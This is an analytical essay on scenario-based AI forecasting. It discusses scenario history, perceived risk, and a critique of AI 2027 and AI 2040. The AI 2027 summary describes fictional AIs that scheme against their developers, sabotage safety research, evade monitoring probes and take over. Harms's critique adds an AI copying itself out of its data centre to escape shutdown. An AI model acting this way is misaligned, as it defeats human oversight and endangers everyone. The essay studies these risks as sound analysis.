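# How scenario-based forecasting shapes the perceived risk of AI futures

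## What is an AI scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop over some years and what would follow from it. Research groups, governments and AI companies publish scenarios ranging from a few paragraphs to a book. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, although definitions vary. Some also cover superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. People who write scenarios often deny that they are predicting anything, even though a scenario with dates and events looks like a prediction. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes its own set of AI futures as "not predictive".

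A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that events can later confirm or count against. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 15 percent chance that by the end of 2032 an AI system will run the electricity grid of some European country with no human operator on shift. In January 2033 anyone can check. If such a grid exists, that counts against her forecast but doesn't prove it wrong, because she gave it some chance of happening. If she has made a hundred forecasts at 15 percent and sixty of them have come true, her probabilities are unreliable.

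The same future can be told as a story. In 2028 a grid company lets an AI system draft switching orders, which engineers approve one by one. During a heatwave the next summer, the engineers approve orders too slowly, a city loses power for nine hours, and the regulator allows the system to act first and report afterwards. Two winters pass without a blackout. The company cuts the night shift, then the day shift, and in 2032 it closes the control room.

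This story is a scenario, an account of how a future could come about, with causes, actors and a sequence of events. It includes details that the forecast leaves out, such as why a cautious regulator might give way and when somebody could have refused. But it gives no probability and follows only one route. The forecast's 15 percent covers every route to an unstaffed grid, including those nobody has thought of, so this particular story must be less likely than that. If each of its four steps (the trial, the new rule after the blackout, the quiet winters, the closure) has a 50 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 6 percent.

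Suppose the story continues in 2033, when an engineer discovers that the system has been leaving small faults out of its reports. In one ending, the company tells the regulator and brings the operators back. In another, it decides a new crew would cost too much and keeps quiet. The company's choice is the branch point, the event or decision after which a story splits into different endings, and everything before it is the shared opening.

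A scenario set is a group of scenarios published together to cover different ways the future could go. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives the economist Anton Korinek's three scenarios as a very small example. In one, business goes on as usual, and in the other two, AGI arrives in about twenty years or in about five. A scenario in this sense is little more than one value of one variable, and it need not include a story.

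Specialists have disagreed about what "scenario" means since the 1960s. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tried to settle the question by counting the words used in published definitions. They searched the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are" and found 405 passages, of which 77 were definitions. In those 77, "future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. They then wrote a composite definition, in which a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped by forces outside its users' control, that belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

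A story is "plausible" in this composite's sense if its causes are sufficient to produce its effects and its steps do not contradict one another. It can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, as the grid story is. Spaniol and Rowland discarded statements about what a scenario is *not*, to keep words like "forecast" from being counted as defining terms, so their composite does not show whether a scenario may also be a forecast. They also drew mainly on one school of scenario planning, which emphasizes plausibility, while other schools work with probable or preferred futures.

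Official glossaries distinguish scenarios from forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 definition, as reproduced on the energy-modelling wiki openmod, describes a scenario as a plausible description built on consistent assumptions and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". In practice, people apply the distinction less strictly, and some forecasters think separating the two has done harm. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that people who build scenarios still neglect forecasting, and that it remains unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories.

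### Three uses of scenarios

Much of the disagreement eases once one asks what a given scenario is for. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by the question a user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative (more often "exploratory") scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how someone can reach a specific target. They include the predictive kind because many practitioners call predictions scenarios, though they concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, early developers of the method, would have rejected that usage.

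FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a guide for practitioners, lists two types for each use. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts of the likely course or what-if studies, which work out the consequences of a stated condition. An investor in the grid company would want a forecast, and an insurer might ask what happens if the heatwave comes. Exploratory scenarios are external when they vary forces the user cannot control, and strategic when they vary the user's own choices. Normative scenarios begin with a target, and are preserving if people can reach it by adjusting present arrangements or transforming if those arrangements stand in the way. A trade union that wants a human in every control room in 2035 could start from that year and work backwards to the laws it needs.

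The target may also be something to prevent. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn co-founded, describes the normative approach as choosing a future to achieve or avoid and then asking what events might lead there. Planners may pick a rather implausible goal, such as world government or total disarmament, and accept implausible steps toward it, because the purpose is to focus attention. A story in which AI destroys humanity can be a normative scenario in this sense, and a writer can publish it in good faith while thinking the outcome improbable.

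The text of a scenario doesn't establish whether it is meant as a prediction or an exploration. Someone might write the grid story as an exploration and include the heatwave because it forces a hard choice on the regulator. A reader who takes the story as a prediction will think the writer got it wrong if the summer of 2029 turns out cool, and she can fairly reply that she never claimed it would be hot. But if she privately thinks the story is likely, the label "exploratory" also lets her spread that belief without having to answer for it later.

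Some readers mistook *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome on population and natural resources, for a prophecy when it was a what-if study. Goeminne and Mutombo argue in *The field of scenarios* that its figures, which came from a computer model called World3, described where the world was heading if no profound change occurred. They attribute the distrust that followed largely to a misunderstanding of what such information is for, and they think the report's main effect was the debate it started.

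### From RAND to Shell

The modern method began with stories about nuclear war. According to the magazine strategy+business, Kahn was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, in the late 1940s when he started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an anecdote in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the old film term "scenario" because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story or myth more than forecasting.

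Kahn wanted people to think in detail about nuclear war, a subject they preferred to avoid. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies, according to Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*, and introduced the general public to questions previously familiar only to strategists. Its war scenarios included casualty estimates and, as Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes, accounts of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

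The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events "that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The writer starts with the situation and then finds a path to it. In the RAND paper *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) considered this the main weakness of defence scenarios. The client named a war, the analyst supplied a story leading to it, and the reader could only accept or reject the result. He proposed building several alternative contexts first and letting a range of scenarios emerge from them.

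Pierre Wack and Edward Newland developed the method for business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) writes that he and his colleagues at Shell's French company already knew Kahn's approach. He objected to forecasts because forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their work is often right in calm years and earns trust, but fails when a major shift arrives. His early attempts at an alternative were disappointing. Combining two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, produced four scenarios that did not help with any decision.

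In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply broke down around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the B family, enough energy became available, as most managers expected. The team wrote the B scenarios to discredit that expectation, not to forecast what would happen. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge oil finds in every province at once, though Shell's own exploration staff gave each province alone a 30 percent chance. It also required producing countries to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and a world without spare capacity to never have an emergency.

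The managers were impressed, but Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. He concluded that he should have aimed to change how decision-makers saw reality, not just to produce a good document.

The A family was right about the direction but placed the crisis, which came in the autumn of 1973, about two years too late. The work still became famous as a forecast. The introduction to Wack's article credited scenario planning with preparing Shell for the oil crisis, though not for its timing. A later article in the same magazine, Harvard Business Review (2013), insisted that Shell's scenarios had never really been about prediction.

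Wack also had a stake in the success he described, because he had run the department responsible and was consulting on scenarios when he wrote. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of the company's scenario archives, is more sceptical. It treats the scenarios as tools of influence, with which Shell could show its own managers, governments and the public futures that suited an oil company, at a time when oil producers and environmentalists were both talking about limits. According to both accounts, Shell took its early scenarios to Western governments as well as to its own staff.

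AI researchers have started using scenarios partly because forecasting has worked poorly for them. Convergence Analysis points out that AI experts disagree widely and give different answers when a question is worded differently, and it recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasts. Planners test a strategy against several futures, see where it works and where it fails, and so learn which questions are worth forecasting. People disagree about whether to attach probabilities to the scenarios themselves.

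### The parts of perceived risk

Kahn and Wack both wanted scenarios to change how people thought. A scenario about a danger could change any of the four parts of perceived risk, which is how dangerous something seems to a person. Judged probability is the chance they give the event when asked. Judged severity is how bad they think it would be. Worry is a feeling, and someone can worry more about an unlikely event than about a nearly certain one. Psychological closeness is how near the event feels to their own life, which is distinct from how likely they think it is.

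Suppose a nurse in Lisbon gives the unstaffed grid a 15 percent chance, then reads a version of the story set in her own city, with a blackout in a hospital like hers. The story contains no new evidence about grids or regulators, so she may reasonably stay at 15 percent, even though the event now feels closer and perhaps worries her more. A page on what a week without power does to dialysis patients might raise only her estimate of the severity. A table of expert forecasts could raise her probability from 15 to 30 percent while leaving her calm.

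The parts of perceived risk can change separately because they depend on different information. Readers can judge probability from evidence about causes and frequencies, severity from a description of consequences, and closeness from familiar people and places. Any of these judgments can affect worry, as can the reader's temperament. So readers who report more worry after reading a scenario do not necessarily think the event is more likely, and a survey that measures only perceived probability may miss most of the scenario's effect.

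### The most likely year and the median year

Readers can also misread scenarios that include dates, and simple arithmetic clears up the mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that a writer holds the following beliefs about the year AGI will arrive.

| Year of arrival | Chance of that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% |
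| 2030 | 7% | 35% |
| 2031 | 5% | 40% |
| 2032 | 4% | 44% |
| 2033 | 3% | 47% |
| 2034 | 3% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50%, with no single year above 3% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by whose end the chance reaches one half, here 2034. The two lie six years apart because the distribution is skewed: the probability rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over decades. (An average would be no help, since "never" has no date to put into it.)

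A writer with these beliefs who sets a story in the most likely year will choose 2028, even though the odds in the same table are more than four to one against AGI by the end of that year. A reader who mistakes 2028 for her median estimate will think she is far more alarmed about the near future than she is. Readers of scenarios with a year in the title, such as *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, therefore need to know whether that year is a mode, a median, or just a date in the plot.

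## What do the two endings of AI 2027 show, and what do they leave out?

In *AI 2027*, probably the best-known AI scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how an American company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027, and they give the story two endings. The year in the title was their most likely year for AGI, not their median. In the "race" ending, the company continues with an AI system it has reason to distrust, and almost everyone is dead by mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops and builds a safer system, and people live on in great wealth under a government that may or may not still answer to them.

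The AI Futures Project produced AI 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging.

### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present. The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, repeating this until they had a version they found plausible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

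*AI 2027* says it was written with no particular ending in mind, and that this procedure led to the race ending. The slowdown ending was added afterwards to also depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In *Footnotes*, published with the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position.

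The two endings are therefore different kinds of scenario. The race ending is predictive, describing what the authors thought would happen next. The slowdown ending is closer to a normative scenario, because they started with a target, humans still in control, and looked for the most likely path to it. DeWeerd criticised this method in defence scenarios, though the target here is a better outcome. The website presents both endings under the heading "Choose Your Ending", where a reader could easily take them for two forecasts of the same kind.

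AI 2027 describes itself as a forecast. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it recommends neither ending. It considers the choice to slow down better than the choice to race, but it rejects many of the things people do afterwards in both branches. It also denies that its predictions are meant to bring about the future they describe. The story gives no probability for either ending.

AI 2027 becomes less certain as its story goes on, and its two endings come from the least certain part. For 2025 and 2026, it extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It estimates that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. By October 2027, when the story splits, the forecast relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than people. AI 2027 compares this to predicting the moves of a much better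 chess player.

### The shared opening

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company standing in for whichever American developer is ahead, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Agent-1 reaches 1.5 in early 2026. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model the next month. Agent-3 codes better than any human, and by June the multiplier is 10. Agent-4 arrives in September and raises it to about 50, or roughly a year of progress every week.

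Until March 2027, OpenBrain's models reason in written English, which staff can read. Agent-3 instead reasons in long lists of numbers that humans cannot interpret, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese". AI 2027 adds that the AIs that first automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English, in which case people would notice problems much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

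Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks and the appearance of honesty, so it cares about research, knowledge and influence, and treats OpenBrain's written rules as a nuisance. It intends to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. AI 2027 states all this outright, but nobody at OpenBrain knows it.

OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is scheming. Agent-3, which helps to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, as though the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, but such probes also give false alarms. When researchers made other models treacherous on purpose, OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove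 the treachery. These experiments suggest that OpenBrain could not tell if Agent-4 were scheming, but they don't show that it is.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage OpenBrain jointly. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes some extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

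The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, on the same evidence, so whether humanity survives depends on two members' votes. The close vote makes the two outcomes look equally likely, although AI 2027 never says they are. Readers who finish the story thinking that the six who voted to continue were fools are judging them on information the committee did not have.

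### The two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes, and the warning signs go away because Agent-4 is now more cautious. By November Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which gives the committee the kind of evidence that will win its trust. China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. The narrator thinks December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

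During 2028 Agent-5 advises senior officials and manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. It also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. By the end of the year special economic zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs on both sides arrange a peace. Each country replaces its systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs that built it. Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of winning. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, it uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone within hours.

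In the slowdown ending, the committee first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The researchers then build Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English, so people can read its plans. It is also slower, with a research multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

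By December DeepCent has caught up. The President has meanwhile used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's computing power and slowly pulls ahead again. In January 2028 it has Safer-2, which does have the intended goals, and by April Safer-4 is superintelligent.

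In its hurry to keep up, China has built a misaligned system, DeepCent-2. In July it offers to betray its own government, and Safer-4 agrees to leave it a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but the Chinese government hears only about an ordinary peace treaty. Over the next two years poverty disappears. Around 2030 the AIs orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, elections follow, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control".

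| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Who negotiates the US–China peace | Two misaligned AIs, by 2029 | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one, in July 2028 |
| What enforces it | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
| Who holds final power | Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart | The Oversight Committee, unless it gives power up |

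The two endings of AI 2027 are more alike than their names suggest. The "slowdown" delays superintelligence by four months. In both endings, people leave the decisive negotiation to AI systems they cannot follow, and human survival depends mainly on whether the American system is aligned with human interests.

### Is the slowdown believable?

Max Harms shares the fears behind *AI 2027* but rejects its slowdown ending. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, though he speaks only for himself. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown.

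*AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 has no reason to escape from its data centre while people are trusting it with more and more. Harms answers that the slowdown ending shows why it would want to escape. He argues that a system that capable will have read *AI 2027*, will know that a committee might shut it down, and will prepare by copying itself elsewhere. He also doubts that presidents would understand the problem. They are used to leading people, so he thinks they would ask for better oversight of Agent-4 when they needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. He expects the 2028 American election to be far more partisan than the calm contest in the story.

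The plot is still possible despite the point about escape. Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but poor at company politics, or the committee might lock the memory before Agent-4 learned of the vote. But either would be another lucky break. *AI 2027* ends by conceding much of this. It says the slowdown makes optimistic technical assumptions and describes it as a best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles.

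Harms and AI 2027's authors agree that the slowdown ending is a hopeful case, but they disagree about how unlikely it is. A reader who treats the two endings as equally likely will think extinction less likely than Harms does, and perhaps less likely than the authors do. AI 2027 includes the slowdown ending because its authors wanted a hopeful one, so its inclusion isn't evidence that a hopeful outcome has an even chance.

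### The endings nobody wrote

Before the vote, the less worried members of the company warn that a pause could let China take the lead. Neither ending shows what would happen if they were right. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up and then falls behind again because OpenBrain has 50 percent of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10 percent. OpenBrain would have had 20 percent without the forced sale, which is twice DeepCent's share instead of five times.

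AI 2027 argues that AIs are by then doing all the research on both sides, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. Harms, in the same essay for MIRI, expects a side that stops and goes back to weaker models to get "leapfrogged". He also thinks China might have caught up or moved ahead by August 2027, using better algorithms on fewer chips.

In an ending where China leads, DeepCent might build a misaligned system that kills everyone, as in the race ending, or an obedient one that gives the Chinese government the power the Oversight Committee has in the slowdown ending. Some opponents of a pause fear the obedient system most. Because AI 2027 leaves it out, the comparison between its endings understates the possible harm from slowing down, and a reader worried about China can't weigh that harm against the risk of extinction.

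Harms also argues that the story has too few companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ from one another but are close in ability, and he expects them to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its rivals three to nine months behind. If several developers were nearly level, a vote by one company's committee would settle much less, since the others could carry on.

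The AI Futures Project later took up this possibility itself in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain. It explains the change by pointing to the start of 2026, when a few companies were competing for the lead. Harms's criticism has held up well on this point.

Both endings also assume that nothing much goes wrong on the way to superintelligence. Harms calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and attributes this to the way it was written. A writer who always picks the most plausible next step will leave out every war, scandal and surprise law because each is unlikely, even though at least one such shock will almost certainly happen. If ten shocks each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 65 percent. Harms thinks shocks can delay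 progress more than they can speed it up. He also believes that none of the authors is more than 95 percent sure of seeing transformative AI within twenty years, so they take seriously a future in which progress stalls for decades, but they don't depict it.

The endings also leave out limited disasters. Outside testers in the story find that a public version of Agent-3 could guide amateurs in making a biological weapon, but no one makes one. In the race ending, people later remember warnings about engineered plagues, mass disinformation and market crashes, none of which came true. An AI accident that killed ten thousand people and left governments standing might have changed the committee's vote, or led to strict laws a year earlier. *AI 2027* does not claim that its two endings cover everything, and its authors explored many other branches while writing and offered prizes for the best alternative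 scenarios. But someone who reads only *AI 2027* sees just two outcomes, total loss and enormous wealth.

### Who holds power in the hopeful ending

Towards the end of the slowdown, AI 2027 raises the question of who rules the future without answering it. The Oversight Committee, which controls the AIs, has grown to between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the President. It mostly keeps out of the 2028 election by giving both candidates the same AI help. AI 2027 suggests that this cannot last, and that the committee must eventually either surrender its power or use it to subvert democracy.

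AI 2027 treats it as plausible that the committee controlling the AIs would seize power, and also that it wouldn't. A member might reveal a plot to Congress, which could then demand control of the AIs and eventually pass it on to the public. Or ambitious members might purge the rest. Some might hold on to power for fear that a superintelligent investigator working for someone else could uncover their old crimes. A committee that seized power could probably keep it indefinitely.

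Later summaries have been bleaker than the text. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog, Alexander gives the likely outcomes in *AI 2027* as "oligarchy or extinction". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, write that the scenario ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Both summaries leave out the possibility that the committee gives its power back.

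Calling the slowdown ending "hopeful" obscures how much power a few people hold in it. Even if the Oversight Committee behaves well, the ending includes a superintelligent surveillance system and an election whose winner avoids saying who controls the AIs. In a note to the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for those who can shape all later generations as they please. They identify the Conditioners as Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and as the Oversight Committee in the slowdown.

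In the slowdown ending, the forced sale that keeps OpenBrain ahead of China also puts most American AI under one committee, so it reduces the danger of China taking the lead but increases the danger of concentrated power. This ending is far better than the race ending because people survive. It would look alarming compared with an ordinary democracy, but AI 2027 has no ending of that kind.

### AI 2040: Plan A

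In July 2026 most of the same team published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* are among the six authors that readers list in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander wrote some of the text but is not one of the six. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, said the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

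Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other, so it has to hold even if both cheat as much as they can. The governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. Then they trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for data centres the size of small cities. The team estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

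Both countries then raise a limit on AI capability at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most gifted humans. They confine these systems to guarded data centres, have other AIs watch them, and put them to work on the alignment problem. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to run ordinary government, and superintelligence comes after this handover.

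Alexander gives several reasons against a longer delay. Treaties collapse, as New START, the nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia, did when it broke down in 2023 over Ukraine, before expiring in 2026. The missing 1.5 percent of chips could support a secret project, which the team thinks would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find every computer capable of it.

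The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a secret project in this scenario stays hidden and moves fast enough to win. One reader objected that China could sign the treaty, cheat, and come out ahead even if its secret project failed, because the treaty would have slowed the United States. This gives China a reason to sign in bad faith, which the plan already assumes it might do. The objection would be more serious if the hidden share of chips were much larger than 1.5 percent.

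*AI 2040* fills several of the gaps in *AI 2027*. Its hopeful path takes years instead of months. The United States and China stay level by design, which addresses the fear that a pause would put China ahead. Existing companies keep training models under shared rules, and everyone in the world can use the results, so there is no merged company controlled by a single committee.

The AI Futures Project also sketches other plans, including Plan B and Plan S, in shorter scenarios. One of the team's writers explained in the project's online discussion that he gave these less detail and no definite outcome. Plan S is a much longer halt. One participant, summing up what another seemed to prefer, described a version that would try to gain more than 25 years. The team considers Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". One commenter took the team's case for Plan A to be that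 any treaty will eventually collapse and the race will resume, so delay is worth having only if safety research gets ahead in the meantime. Another commenter replied that a long halt would leave time to raise human intelligence, producing people better able to solve the problem. A writer on the team doubted this, since smarter people might just race faster.

The biggest remaining omission is how the United States comes to want the agreement. Alexander acknowledges that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while every other country acts according to its interests. The scenario therefore examines whether a deal would hold once Washington had chosen it, but not how likely Washington is to choose it. In *AI 2027*, which the same people wrote as an attempt at prediction, diplomats consider very similar agreements in December 2027, with ways of checking compliance already in development. The main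 problem there is "not technical but political", and the two governments end up doing nothing.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement identifies two further political assumptions in the newer scenario. The first is that by 2028 American leaders have accepted that AI is a race against China to superintelligence, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The second is that the government does not take over the AI companies in any branch of the story. The reader thinks a takeover is more likely than a treaty that leaves the companies in private hands, because the legal powers exist, the companies are unpopular, and the simplest promise tends to win an election. *AI 2027* did include a partial takeover, so the newer scenario covers less on this point.

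The technical assumptions have critics too. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres useless. He wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. Another participant pointed out that Plan A also slows work on algorithms. A Plan A author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them.

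The main story of *AI 2040* also does not deal with the possibility that AI progress stalls by itself. Alexander admits that if the world is heading only for a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters. The plan could still do harm in that case, because a treaty that slowed AI would delay those inventions without preventing any catastrophe.

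## What is lost or gained by sorting AI futures into good and bad?

Binary framing presents only two possible futures, usually one good and one bad. *AI 2027* is a recent example, with one ending in near-extinction and another in great wealth, but the practice is old. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and found four main hopes, each with a matching fear.

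| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

Whether a machine fulfils a hope or the matching fear depends on who controls it. A machine that does all the work brings ease to people who can decide what it does and who gets the proceeds, but makes everyone else obsolete. A hopeful story and a frightening one can therefore be about the same machine. In *AI 2027*, the race ending is an uprising, while the slowdown ending is close to dominance because an American committee ends up directing the AI that shapes the world.

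Cave and Dihal's pairs of hopes and fears allow a future to be partly good and partly bad. For example, someone might live to 150 but have nothing to do. *Scary Robots*, a public survey built on their categories, asked respondents to evaluate eight claims separately, so the same person could welcome ease and dread alienation. A story with two endings usually puts most of the hopes in one and most of the fears in the other.

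### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The best reason to sort AI futures into just two groups is that some outcomes leave nobody able to correct them. If an AI system causes a week-long blackout, engineers can repair the grid and legislators can change the rules, but nobody could undo the damage if AI killed everyone or took permanent control of the world. A poor or unjust future may still contain people who can improve it, so someone who wants the long run to go well could reasonably care more about whether the world survives with people in charge than about how good it is at first.

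In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care more about the safety of technological development than its speed. He reasons that advanced technology could sustain a vast number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so each year of delay means fewer of those lives are lived, but extinction would prevent all of them.

He condensed the advice into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In an existential catastrophe, intelligent life from Earth either dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. People could survive one. Examples might include a permanent global dictatorship or a world in which a misaligned AI kept some humans alive but created almost nothing of value. Every future that avoids existential catastrophe counts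 as OK, however much better some are than others.

### When avoiding catastrophe makes the future worse

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi dispute maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. They imagine that small terrorist groups have gained the means to kill everyone, and that there is a 1 percent chance they will do so within the century. A strong world government would remove the danger. Under maxipok, that makes it the right choice, even though it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

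Suppose the surviving future is worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it. The expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks the action and b marks the baseline without it. The world government adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 to expected value by reducing the risk, but subtracts 5 by making civilisation worse, since 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4. Under Maxipok, only the gain of 1 counts. With these values, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

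The rule would be safe if people could do little to change the quality of a future in which humanity survives. MacAskill and Assadi call the necessary assumption Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures cluster near zero value and near some very high value, with little in between, and that no action can move the future outside those clusters. Bostrom recognized that his concept relied on a similar assumption, writing that it works best when the likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less well when they vary continuously.

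Futures might cluster if, as Bostrom suggested, many sufficiently good civilisations would drift toward the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity capturing whatever comes close enough. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might arrange never to hear the arguments that would change his mind. Great wealth could leave people with more to spend on their ideals once they had satisfied their own wants, but those ideals might be mistaken, and they could spend the surplus on endless temples to a favourite god.

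Futures would also cluster if there were a low limit on how good a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi consider a world where a hundred billion people live happily in freedom and peace, with very little suffering among animals. Their common-sense intuition is that no better world would justify giving this one up for a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of the improvement, which suggests that this world is already close to the limit. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future could be, since a hell ten times larger looks roughly ten times worse. Bad futures would then differ enormously from one another, and making the worst of them milder might do more good than ensuring survival.

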